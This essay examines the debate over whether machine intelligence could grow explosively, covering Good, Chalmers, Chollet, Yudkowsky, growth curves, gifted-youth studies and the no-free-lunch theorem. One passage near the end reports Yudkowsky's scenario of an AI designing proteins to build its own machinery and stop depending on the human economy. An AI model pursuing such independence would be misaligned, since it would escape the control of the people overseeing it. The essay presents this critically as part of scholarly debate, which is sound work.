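# Does Intelligence Grow Linearly or Explosively? The Dispute over Self-Improvement and Externalist Accounts of Intelligence

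## What the dispute over growth is about

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs when machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, and for decades it drew more interest on internet forums and in popular books than in universities. Many of the people who build AI now take it seriously. In August 2026 Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", a looser name for the same event. Axios added that no company had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains in ability speed up its next gains, because people still chose the research goals and checked the results. A month later, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua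 Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. One day before that report, Naam (2026) had made the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued against the forecast of explosive growth since 2012. Unlike most sceptics, he also doubts the view of intelligence behind it.

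### Good's argument and the seed AI

Good had the germ of the idea by 1959. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The argument that Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) runs as follows, with step 4 spelled out where Good left it implicit:

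1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on down the line.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

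Step 4 is the weak point. If people built a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can build something better than itself, because it can do better than its builders did. But this establishes only one generation of improvement. For improvement to continue at length, each gain in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named this assumption the proportionality thesis and judged it the most crucial in the argument. Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks the argument deserves to be taken seriously, also described how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain might yield only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would then be more intelligent than its maker, but the sequence would never rise more than about 21 percent above where it began. Good wrote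 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a series of ever more intelligent machines does not guarantee one.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and declined to guess at the principles of its successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more definite account. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley when he and the economist Robin Hanson published their long exchange on the subject as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In 1998 he had coined the term "seed AI" for a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. When such a program improves part of itself, such as the routine by which it learns, it becomes a slightly better programmer. It can then find improvements that it could not find before, including further improvements to the part it has just changed. Yudkowsky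 contrasted this with human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating pace while the brain that produces it has stayed much the same.

Accounts differ on how intelligent a seed AI would be at the start. According to LessWrong's entry *Seed AI*, it would probably begin with minimal intelligence and work its way up to the human level. Chollet describes a seed AI that already slightly surpasses people. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepted that description as "more or less" what he had meant, but by then he preferred the wider question of capability gain, meaning how the power of a thinking system scales with more resources and more optimisation. Self-rewriting is only one input to capability gain. He noted that programs that play the board game Go had just improved at startling speed without anything resembling a seed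 AI.

### Chollet's two theses

Chollet created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks, and later co-founded the ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract reasoning puzzles he designed (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He is not sceptical about AI in general, and The Decoder reported that his research laboratory, Ndea, aims to build systems that improve themselves through experience. This is consistent with his position in a 2019 interview (AI Podcast, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*), where he granted that recursive self-improvement is real and denied only that it typically ends in an explosion.

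Chollet holds two theses. The first, the *situational thesis*, is that intelligence belongs to a brain together with its body, surroundings, tools and culture. In another part of the interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. If he is right, tuning the brain alone cannot raise intelligence without limit. This is an externalist account of intelligence, but it has little to do with what philosophers usually call externalism, the view that what a person's words and thoughts *mean* depends partly on the world around that person.

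The *linear thesis* is about how fast self-improving systems progress. Chollet thinks they progress steadily or follow an S-shaped curve that flattens out, and his main example is science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued that science has advanced linearly even though the number of scientists and their computing power grew exponentially. The claim is stronger than the word "linear" suggests, because on his model a self-improving AI without such growing resources would slow down and stagnate.

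Either thesis could be true without the other. The situational thesis, that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, does not determine how fast civilisations get better at solving problems. Chalmers combines an externalist view with the possibility of an explosion. With Andy Clark he wrote the 1998 paper on the "extended mind", which counts some tools as parts of a person's mind, and he lists a brain embedded in an ever more sophisticated environment among the things that might start an explosion. Conversely, even if intelligence sits entirely inside the skull or the server, progress may be slow if each discovery about how to improve it is much harder than the last. Chollet's 2012 post makes this kind of argument. He mentioned there that the very definition of intelligence gave him reasons to reject the explosion, but he set them aside because he did not need them.

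By 2017 he was using the situational thesis as a reason for the linear one. His essay of that year argues that the brain is one part of a larger system, so improving it soon leaves some other part as the bottleneck. Yudkowsky's reply cites the essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while the Lifeboat Foundation's copy is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. "Implausibility" fits the argument better, because evidence about how self-improving systems have behaved so far can make an explosion implausible, but showing that one is impossible would take something more like a proof.

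### Linear, exponential and explosive growth

Take a quantity that stands at 100 and is growing by 10 a year. Three different futures are compatible with that start.

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and initially grows by 10 a year. Under *linear* growth it adds the same amount every year and reaches 200 after ten years. Under *exponential* growth it adds the same percentage every year, here 10 percent, and reaches about 260. Under *explosive* growth the percentage rises. A simple example is the equation dx/dt = kx², in which the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the level. With k = 0.001 and a level of 100, the increase is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 a year, as in the other two cases. But the percentage growth rate is k times the level, so it is 10 percent at 100, 20 percent at 200 and 100 percent at 1,000.

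| Year | Linear | Exponential | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 125 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | no finite value |

The solution of the equation is x = 1,000/(10 − t), where t is the number of years, and its denominator reaches zero at year ten. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. The sum of these intervals never exceeds ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year ten. In the first two years, however, the three paths are so close that any noise in the data would hide the difference.

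Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic in a 1996 article, which Chalmers quotes and Yudkowsky later marked obsolete. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all of them together take four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion*, since the machines think faster without necessarily thinking better, and credits Ray Solomonoff with first describing it in 1985.

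No real quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics rule it out, and that finite energy would do so even in a universe without them. An equation such as dx/dt = kx² can therefore describe growth only for a limited time, and some factor it omits must limit growth before year ten. Yudkowsky agrees that there are limits, since a growing mind cannot expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms. But he replies that a limit is reassuring only if it is low, since a supernova's temperature is also finite but still extremely high.

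With infinity ruled out, "explosion" needs another definition. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defined it as a rapid increase to superintelligence, and his original article put superintelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He counted decades as rapid, though he thought years a reasonable guess for the later steps. This definition concerns the level reached and the time taken, and the shape of the curve determines neither. If k in the example is a hundred times smaller, the curve keeps its explosive shape, but the first doubling takes five centuries. Exponential growth can also be slow. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gave the example of a savings account at 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but makes nobody suddenly rich. At a high enough constant rate, though, exponential growth could take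 machines from human level to superintelligence within a few years, which would be an explosion by Chalmers's definition.

### Linear on which scale?

The same growth can be exponential or linear depending on the scale used to measure it, a further difficulty that affects Chollet's linear thesis more than anything else in the dispute. If a quantity measures 100, 200, 400 and 800 at the end of four successive decades, its growth is exponential. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the same measurements become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the growth is linear.

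Computer chess shows how easily the choice of unit can mislead. Princeton CITP observed that the strength of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, and took this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. It argued that if designing better machines is like playing better chess, Good's explosion does not follow. But it measured strength in Elo points, and linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. A player with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A program that gains 1,000 points has odds of more than 300 to 1 of beating its earlier version.

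The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper against the singularity hypothesis is the subject of the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, relies on work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers do not seem to have become 33 million times more intelligent. At least in chess, though, whether the gains count as linear depends on the units of measurement as much as on the machines.

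Chalmers recognized that the choice of measure is a problem for his own side too. If the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He proposed allowing only measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". For anyone who doubts that intelligence is one measurable thing, he suggested dropping the word and discussing particular abilities instead. A system could use its programming skill to become better at programming, and the question would then be which other abilities improve along with it.

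Changing the scale does not remove every difference between growth paths. A logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, but it does not straighten the explosive path in the table, because the number of doublings also grows without limit as year ten approaches. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound and compared raising it to making a ball rounder. Intelligence measured on such a scale cannot grow explosively, but what the system is able to do still could, just as a maximum exam score of 100 percent does not limit how much a student can know.

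Calling growth "linear" means nothing without a measure, and Chollet and Yudkowsky often have different ones in mind. Chollet means understanding and impact. He wrote in 2012 that physics did not get fifty times better between 1940 and 1990, and he dismissed patent counts because they measure how many people work in a field. When he later claimed that no complex real-world system multiplies itself by a constant factor at each step, Yudkowsky replied that the output of the world economy is an obvious counterexample. This refutes the general claim but not the narrower one about science, since economic output can grow exponentially while understanding grows by equal steps. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had been linear recently, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified mind to have the same trouble.

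The argument begins with the situational thesis and the question of whether any intelligence is general, because these determine whether a machine's intelligence could grow or only that of the civilisation around it. How fast it could grow depends on evidence from the history of science, the mathematics of feedback and the bottlenecks outside the improving system. AI systems that do AI research now offer the most direct evidence on both what can grow and how fast.

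## Chollet's claim that situation limits an individual mind

In his 2017 essay, Chollet attacks the view of intelligence as a "brain in jar". In a nearly line-by-line reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says he knows of no major technical writer on the subject who holds this view. So both men accept that a mind needs surroundings to work in, but they disagree about how much those surroundings limit a mind as it improves.

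The first half of the essay amounts to this argument:

1. A brain works only in the kind of body it evolved for. A human brain in an octopus would probably fail.
2. A brain develops human intelligence only if it grows up among people. Feral children do not develop it.
3. Even a gifted brain that grows up among people can do only what their way of life allows. A potential genius of 10,000 years ago had little to work with.
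4. Today, people with very high IQs do not gain power in proportion to their gifts.
5. So the environment, and not the brain, now limits what a person can achieve.
6. So nobody can make a machine arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone.

Chollet also argues that no intelligence is general, citing the "no free lunch" theorem about problem-solving algorithms, but these steps do not depend on that argument. The octopus, the feral child and the prehistoric genius are all examples of good brains in bad situations. A machine that researchers built in a modern laboratory with internet access would be in an unusually good situation, so Chollet's case depends mostly on the claim about IQ.

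### An octopus's body and a childhood without people

Chollet imagines putting a newly made human brain into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs, or live more than a few days. He says the human brain has hardwired expectations about its body, such as hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that moves. Without a body that fits these expectations, human intelligence could not begin to take control.

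Yudkowsky replies that a built-in expectation may be fixed or may be only a starting guess. In his coin-flip example, one predictor always gives heads a 73 percent chance. Another starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and it estimates the chance of heads as (heads seen + 1) ÷ (flips seen + 2), which is also 73 percent at first. If the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, the fixed predictor stays wrong, while the learner's estimate falls to about 13 percent after 1,000 flips and about 8 percent after 10,000. The motor cortex, which directs movement, could resemble either predictor, and nobody has done the experiment that would settle the question.

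People might not need the motor cortex to adapt in any case. Yudkowsky expects that a group of people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot through deliberate practice, just as people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, though their distant ancestors did neither. They could also train a machine-learning program to move the arms for them, which he thinks is the closest parallel to a seed AI.

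The octopus thought experiment makes it plausible that a mind in an unfamiliar body starts at a disadvantage, but it does not show how long the disadvantage would last, which is what matters for an explosion. If a machine needed three days to master a strange body, its progress would hardly slow. Chollet needs the stronger claim that a mind requires a great deal of experience and can gather it only slowly. Both are true of people, since every child starts again from nothing, but engineers can copy what one machine has learned into the next.

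Chollet uses feral children to argue that a brain depends on culture as well as on a body. He concedes that the evidence is scarce, but describes children who spent their early lives away from people as "effectively animals", unable to learn to speak even after returning to society. Such children have usually suffered severe neglect as well, so their cases cannot isolate the effect of missing culture.

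Yudkowsky compares children raised without human contact with animals that grow up without light. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, does not develop well without visual input, but nobody concludes that light contains the design of the visual cortex. Organisms can evolve to rely on anything that is present in every generation's surroundings. If children in the distant past had often spent their early years in darkness, they might well have evolved eyes that generated simple shapes for the developing brain. Human children have almost always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop without company. The lack of an evolved solution also does not rule out a designed one. Engineers have built with steel and wheels, although no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs.

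This reply refutes the inference that because development needs an input, the input holds the intelligence. It also exposes a tension between Chollet's two examples. The octopus example depends on a brain full of built-in structure, whereas the feral child example helps him most if the brain contains little until culture fills it. Yudkowsky remarks that a visual cortex that was really a blank slate should easily take over an octopus's eyes.

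Still, the reply does not show how much of human ability comes from culture, and some abilities, such as speaking French or doing algebra, plainly depend on it a lot. It is less clear what a machine would lack, because people have already written down a large part of what a child absorbs. A machine with access to those records would not be in the feral child's position.

### The genius of 10,000 years ago

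In his next example, Chollet keeps the brain and body the same and changes only the surroundings. A highly gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. He thinks the situation is only a bit better for most people today, and sees no sign that their surroundings offer more than their brains could make use of.

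The example is good evidence that surroundings matter enormously. If people's brains were much the same then as now, something else must explain nearly all the difference between the achievements of the two periods. Yudkowsky does not dispute this, but he asks whether technology will be more advanced in a hundred years than it is today. If it will be, people have not yet taken every opportunity that their present surroundings offer. Chollet could answer that opportunities come in sequence, each available only after somebody has taken the one before. Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful mind could not then run through the sequence much faster.

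The answer depends on how people spent the 10,000 years. They built the modern environment over some 400 generations, and part of that time went into thinking, such as noticing a pattern, inventing a notation or working out why a machine failed. Another part went into waiting for crops to grow, populations to rise and metals to become cheap. A faster mind shortens the thinking but leaves much of the waiting unchanged. Chollet's example shows how different the two ends of that period are, but not how much of the time between them went into thinking.

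### What very high IQs achieve

Chollet writes that "intelligence is not a superpower". If the brain were the defining factor in solving problems, he argues, people with IQs far outside the normal range would lead lives far outside it too. They would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, but in practice they do not. He made the same case in the full 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he said that many very smart people today are like Einstein when he was a patent clerk. Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time. Without a great problem, Chollet said, a person has only "potential intelligence", and an IQ is "just a number".

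The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered the essay with "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that had defeated everyone else, but Chollet can accept them as examples because he claims only that such people needed the right problem as well as the right brain. His own example, Einstein, supports his case less than it seems to. Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905 while he was still a patent clerk, so a poor job did not stop him. But he did have an education in physics and a problem that was ready to be solved.

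The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gives much better evidence of how much ability matters among the very able than a few anecdotes about geniuses can. Its researchers began in 1971 and planned to follow their participants for 50 years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the study as covering more than 5,000 people in five groups. The researchers found four of the groups by giving the SAT, a test for students about to leave high school, to seventh graders, who are about 12 or 13. An ordinary school test would not have distinguished among these children, since nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum. The fifth group consists of graduate students at leading American science and engineering programmes.

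A review by the study's directors, *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), bears directly on Chollet's claim because it examines whether there is a threshold beyond which more ability makes no difference. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants who had scored in the top 1 percent at age 13 into quarters by score, and compared their accomplishments over 25 years later. The top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research, secured a patent or reached a high income. Similar differences remained when researchers took into account people's level of education and the quality of their universities. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold, and that earlier researchers thought they saw one because they used tests that were too easy, small samples, or outcomes too common to distinguish among the very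 able.

Among 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 44 percent earned doctorates and 15 percent held at least one patent, compared with fewer than 2 percent and about 1 percent of the general population. In a separate group of 259 equally high scorers identified by Duke University, 37 percent earned doctorates and 9 percent held at least one patent. The wider top 1 percent also did far better than average. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) reports that 1,650 people who were in the top 1 percent in mathematics at 13 had secured 681 patents and published 7,572 refereed articles, and that 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university.

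Chollet is right that none of this amounts to taking over the world. The most striking careers that Lubinski and Benbow list among the 320 include a deputy assistant to an American president and the co-director of a large organ-transplant centre. These lives are distinguished, but not "far outside the scope of normal lives", in Chollet's phrase. In a related sample of 677 gifted adolescents, the researchers judged that only 12 percent had become eminent by age 50. But one person in 10,000 amounts to roughly 800,000 people worldwide, so nobody should expect a sample of 320 to contain an Einstein.

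Whether these people gained power in proportion to their intelligence has no definite answer. An IQ score ranks a person against others, so an IQ of 150 does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of an IQ of 100. The top 1 in 10,000 held patents about fifteen times as often as the general population. They were a hundred times rarer than the top 1 percent, but 7.5 percent of them had tenure at research universities, not quite double the rate for the top 1 percent. The surveys were taken at different ages and may have defined research universities slightly differently. The returns to ability can therefore look large or small, depending on whether one cites the patents or the professorships.

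The study also supports Chollet's view that things other than ability matter. Lubinski and Benbow report that interests help predict who achieves what, and that the most successful scientists in the graduate-student group spent more time on their work than their equally well-trained peers. Two 25-year studies found that gifted children who moved through school faster later produced more creative work than others of the same ability. The children weren't randomly assigned to skip ahead, so the more ambitious ones may have pushed for it. Even so, the result is roughly what one would expect if a good brain needs good surroundings.

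### Whether the environment is the limit

A mind can need good surroundings without those surroundings being the limit on what it achieves. Suppose the brain and the environment each have a numerical score. If achievement equals the smaller score, a person with a brain of 10 in an environment of 4 achieves 4, and doubling the brain to 20 changes nothing. If achievement equals their product, the same person achieves 40, and doubling the brain doubles the result. Under either rule, a brain of 10 achieves very little when its environment is close to zero. The octopus, the feral child and the prehistoric genius therefore fit both rules, but only the first rule supports Chollet's conclusion that the brain has stopped mattering.

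The data on gifted children help to distinguish the two. If the environment already limited what very able people could do, differences in ability among them should matter little to their careers. Within the top 1 percent, however, those differences matter considerably. This does not prove that achievement works by multiplication, and the environment may well be the limit for particular people, such as a gifted child with no school to go to. But as a general claim about able people in rich countries, Chollet's fifth step looks false.

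Chollet could reply that the higher scorers did better because they got into better surroundings. The researchers controlled for education and university, but that only partly rules out this explanation, since nobody can control for every useful colleague or lucky project. Yet the reply would weaken his claim, because if ability helps people find better surroundings, then the surroundings are not an independent limit on what a better brain can do.

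On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet said that people have little working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, and that they find it very hard to think five or ten years ahead. He concluded that civilisation has to solve the larger problems, which individuals cannot handle. These limits are a good reason to take civilisation seriously, but they are limits of the brain, so they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the brain is not the bottleneck. A mind with more working memory and a longer view would presumably solve some problems that people now cannot.

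Yudkowsky objects that no observation he knows of about the present world would justify claiming that technology would advance at the same pace if brains ran ten times faster. Slow experiments would offset some of the gain, but they would offset all of it only if researchers spent essentially none of their time waiting for one another to think.

### Minds outside the human range

A correlation among humans can show that ability matters within the range the researchers tested, but not what would happen far beyond it. The returns to ability could level off just above the best human, or they could grow, and a study of 13-year-olds would produce the same results in both cases.

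Yudkowsky argues from biology that the range of human intelligence is narrow. Suppose a new mental ability depended on ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the individual genes. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species before it can evolve much further. On this view, von Neumann had much the same machinery as everyone else, slightly better tuned, so his life cannot show what a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster would do.

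Yudkowsky compares humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95 percent of their genetic material, to show how much a difference in design can matter. A chimpanzee that reasoned as Chollet does could observe that even the cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets and wrongly infer that no human will ever walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky raises the same objection to several of Chollet's other points. For example, Chollet claims that every mind is one piece of a larger system, but Yudkowsky replies that this was true of chimpanzees too and did not stop humans from becoming much smarter.

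The comparison refutes the idea that the best members of one species mark the limit for all minds. It is weaker evidence of what a better brain can do by itself, since no human could have reached the Moon without thousands of years of accumulated technique. The gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects both brains and culture. But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees have lived in human homes and laboratories, surrounded by human tools, and have not learned physics.

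Yudkowsky's other counterexample is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned partly from a vast store of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and a simpler design, and after three days of playing against itself it was far stronger than any person. Yudkowsky points out that human Go is exactly the sort of cultural achievement Chollet has in mind, which masters pass on to children who could never have invented it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that tradition without being taught any of it. He argues that if the limits of human ability do not bound machines at Go, anyone who thinks they bound machines at reasoning or science has to explain the difference.

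Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and it requires nothing outside the computer, so the program could play as many games as its hardware allowed. Nobody can simulate a living cell or a national economy as accurately. When Fridman raised Go in the interview, Chollet granted that rapid growth of ability is "probably possible to some extent" within one specific field.

AlphaGo Zero fits one part of Chollet's account well. He wrote that intelligence can expand only when a mind, its senses and limbs, and its environment develop together. Self-play met this condition because the program's opponent was itself and so improved whenever it did. The program needed a suitable situation, as the situational thesis requires, but that situation was made of software, and the training took three days.

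A high IQ score may also mean something different for a machine than for a person. It is a fair guide to many of a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to be correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that an AI's abilities need not be correlated in this way. A system may do brilliantly on an IQ test but lack broad ability, or have outstanding general intelligence but fail at tasks that look easy. Neither side of the dispute can therefore learn much from the careers of gifted children about what a machine with the same scores would accomplish.

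### Barak's partial agreement

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay after reading Aaronson's harsh comments on it, but he agreed with parts of it, though not with its title. He accepts that the people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, and he mentions the "rather sad story" of William James Sidis, a celebrated child prodigy who spent much of his adult life in obscurity. Barak also shares Chollet's doubts about using IQ to measure machines. When he wrote, an algorithm could already beat most people on IQ tests. He expected one to eventually reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but he did not think this would be much evidence about the danger from AI.

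He draws a different conclusion about progress from the same observations. *Homo sapiens* has made significant progress in about 200,000 years, he writes, so simulating even *average* people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up scientific discovery. Chollet argues from IQ that a cleverer brain brings little extra power, but a machine might differ from people in how many copies of it run and how fast they think, and studies of gifted individuals don't measure the effect of either.

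However, Barak does not expect progress to come mainly from simulated people. He thinks science is already accelerating because people keep using their tools to build better tools, and that this will continue. He agrees with "the alarmists" on one point, that it is dangerous to deploy technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. But he sees little use in describing such technology as a new species with intelligence and consciousness, which he compares to praying to gods of the sun and the sea.

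### The premise the argument still needs

Chollet establishes that ability needs a suitable situation. To conclude that this limits self-improving machines, he must also assume that a better mind cannot improve its situation, or find a better one, quickly enough to matter.

People choose and change their situations, though slowly. A gifted student moves to a better university, and a scientist whose problem no longer yields results picks another or builds a new instrument. Some of these moves would be much easier for a machine. Chollet's patent clerk was a genius who might never have come across the right problem, but the owner of a capable program could set one copy to work on each of a thousand problems and see which ones it could solve. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can design proteins to order. He suggests that it could then build its own biological machinery and would no longer depend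 on most of what the human economy produces.

That last example assumes a great deal, since going from a protein design to an industrial base takes many steps, each requiring materials, equipment and tests that take time. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks supports the missing premise better. If he is right, a machine would improve quickly wherever its surroundings were software, as they were for AlphaGo Zero, and slowly wherever it had to wait for a laboratory, a factory or other people.

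## Whether any intelligence is general

Besides arguing that a mind depends on its situation, Chollet wrote in 2017 that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". If every mind suits only a narrow set of problems, a machine that excels at designing machines might be poor at everything else, and "more intelligent" would mean nothing unless the task was named. Chollet thought a theorem had proved this in the abstract. He added that every intelligent system he knew of was highly specialised: Go programs in playing Go, octopuses in being octopuses, and humans in being human.

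### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite set X of possible solutions and a finite set Y of values that a solution can have. A *problem* is any function f that gives each solution in X a value in Y, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A *search algorithm* is a rule that takes the solutions tried so far, with their values, and picks one that it has not yet tried. Let d be a list of values that an algorithm might find in its first m tries. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

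Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. It follows that if an algorithm's score depends only on the values it finds, all algorithms have the same average score, and none does better than picking solutions at random. The theorem ignores computing time and counts only the number of different solutions tried. Its crucial assumption is that the average gives every possible problem equal weight.

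A game with three cups in a row shows how it works. Each cup either hides a coin (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible problems. A player opens the left cup, then one more, and keeps any coins. Under the *neighbour rule*, a player who finds a coin in the left cup opens the middle cup next, and a player who finds nothing opens the right cup. Under the *contrary rule*, the player opens the right cup after finding a coin and the middle cup after finding nothing.

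| Left, middle, right | Coins found by the neighbour rule | Coins found by the contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals match because the left cup gives no information about the others. Whatever it contains, four arrangements remain possible, and the middle and right cups each have a coin in two of them. Suppose instead that coins come in clumps, so that the arrangements 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 never occur. Over the other six, the neighbour rule finds seven coins and the contrary rule five, because the neighbour rule fits a world where coins clump.

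Wolpert and Macready make the same point. They show that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to be used on, and they use this to explain why general-purpose search methods often work well in practice.

Chollet's summary of the theorem, that no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems, is accurate if "across" means "on average over". But his conclusion doesn't follow. By that standard, a human, an octopus and a coin toss are equally intelligent because they all have the same average, so the standard cannot show that people are specialised or that machines will be. Yudkowsky quotes Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

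Equal weighting also describes a world with almost no regularity. If each problem is written as a string of n binary digits, fewer than 2^(n−9) strings are at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one problem in 500 has a description that saves even ten digits. Nearly all the rest are noise. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky points out that in such a world a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another head. The real world is highly regular, even far beyond the places where people evolved. Humans can work on the Moon because learning from experience still works there. They would be helpless if the charge of each electron were unrelated to the charge of the last.

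*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this reply for machine learning, where a related theorem holds. Averaged over every possible way of sorting items into two classes, every learner classifies 50 percent of unseen items correctly. But the sorting problems that people care about share a lot of structure, and a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn the simple problems. Chollet's argument then establishes only that every learner needs some assumptions about the world. These can be as narrow as "this coin lands heads 73 percent of the time" or as broad as "the world has some simple pattern".

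### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's two coin predictors also show that some learners are more general than others. The fixed guess of 73 percent is the least general. The predictor that learns uses Laplace's rule of succession, here without the head start of 98 imagined flips. The rule assumes only that the coin has some fixed chance θ of landing heads, with every value of θ equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

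∫θ^(M+1)(1−θ)^N dθ ÷ ∫θ^M(1−θ)^N dθ = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before any flips this gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 0.67.

The disadvantage of this extra generality can be measured in bits. A predictor's loss on each flip is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. A 50–50 guess has a loss of one bit, a confident correct guess has a smaller loss, and a confident wrong guess has a much larger one. The table gives the total loss, where lower is better, over 1,000 flips in which heads come up in exactly the stated proportion.

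| Rule | 73% heads | 7% heads | 50% heads, random order | Heads and tails alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 | 1,005 |

Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule does only five bits worse than the fixed guess on the coin that guess fits perfectly, and more than 1,400 bits better on the 7 percent coin. Yudkowsky grants that generality "may not be a free lunch", but says the sacrifice is small.

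Laplace's rule cannot learn the strict alternation in the last column because it uses only the counts of heads and tails, not their order, so it predicts the sequence no better than it predicts a fair coin. A person would soon notice the alternation, and someone who did so after 20 flips and was then 99 percent sure of each flip would need about 34 bits instead of 1,005. People also notice longer cycles, such as one head followed by two tails, for which Laplace's rule would converge on a one-third chance of heads for every flip.

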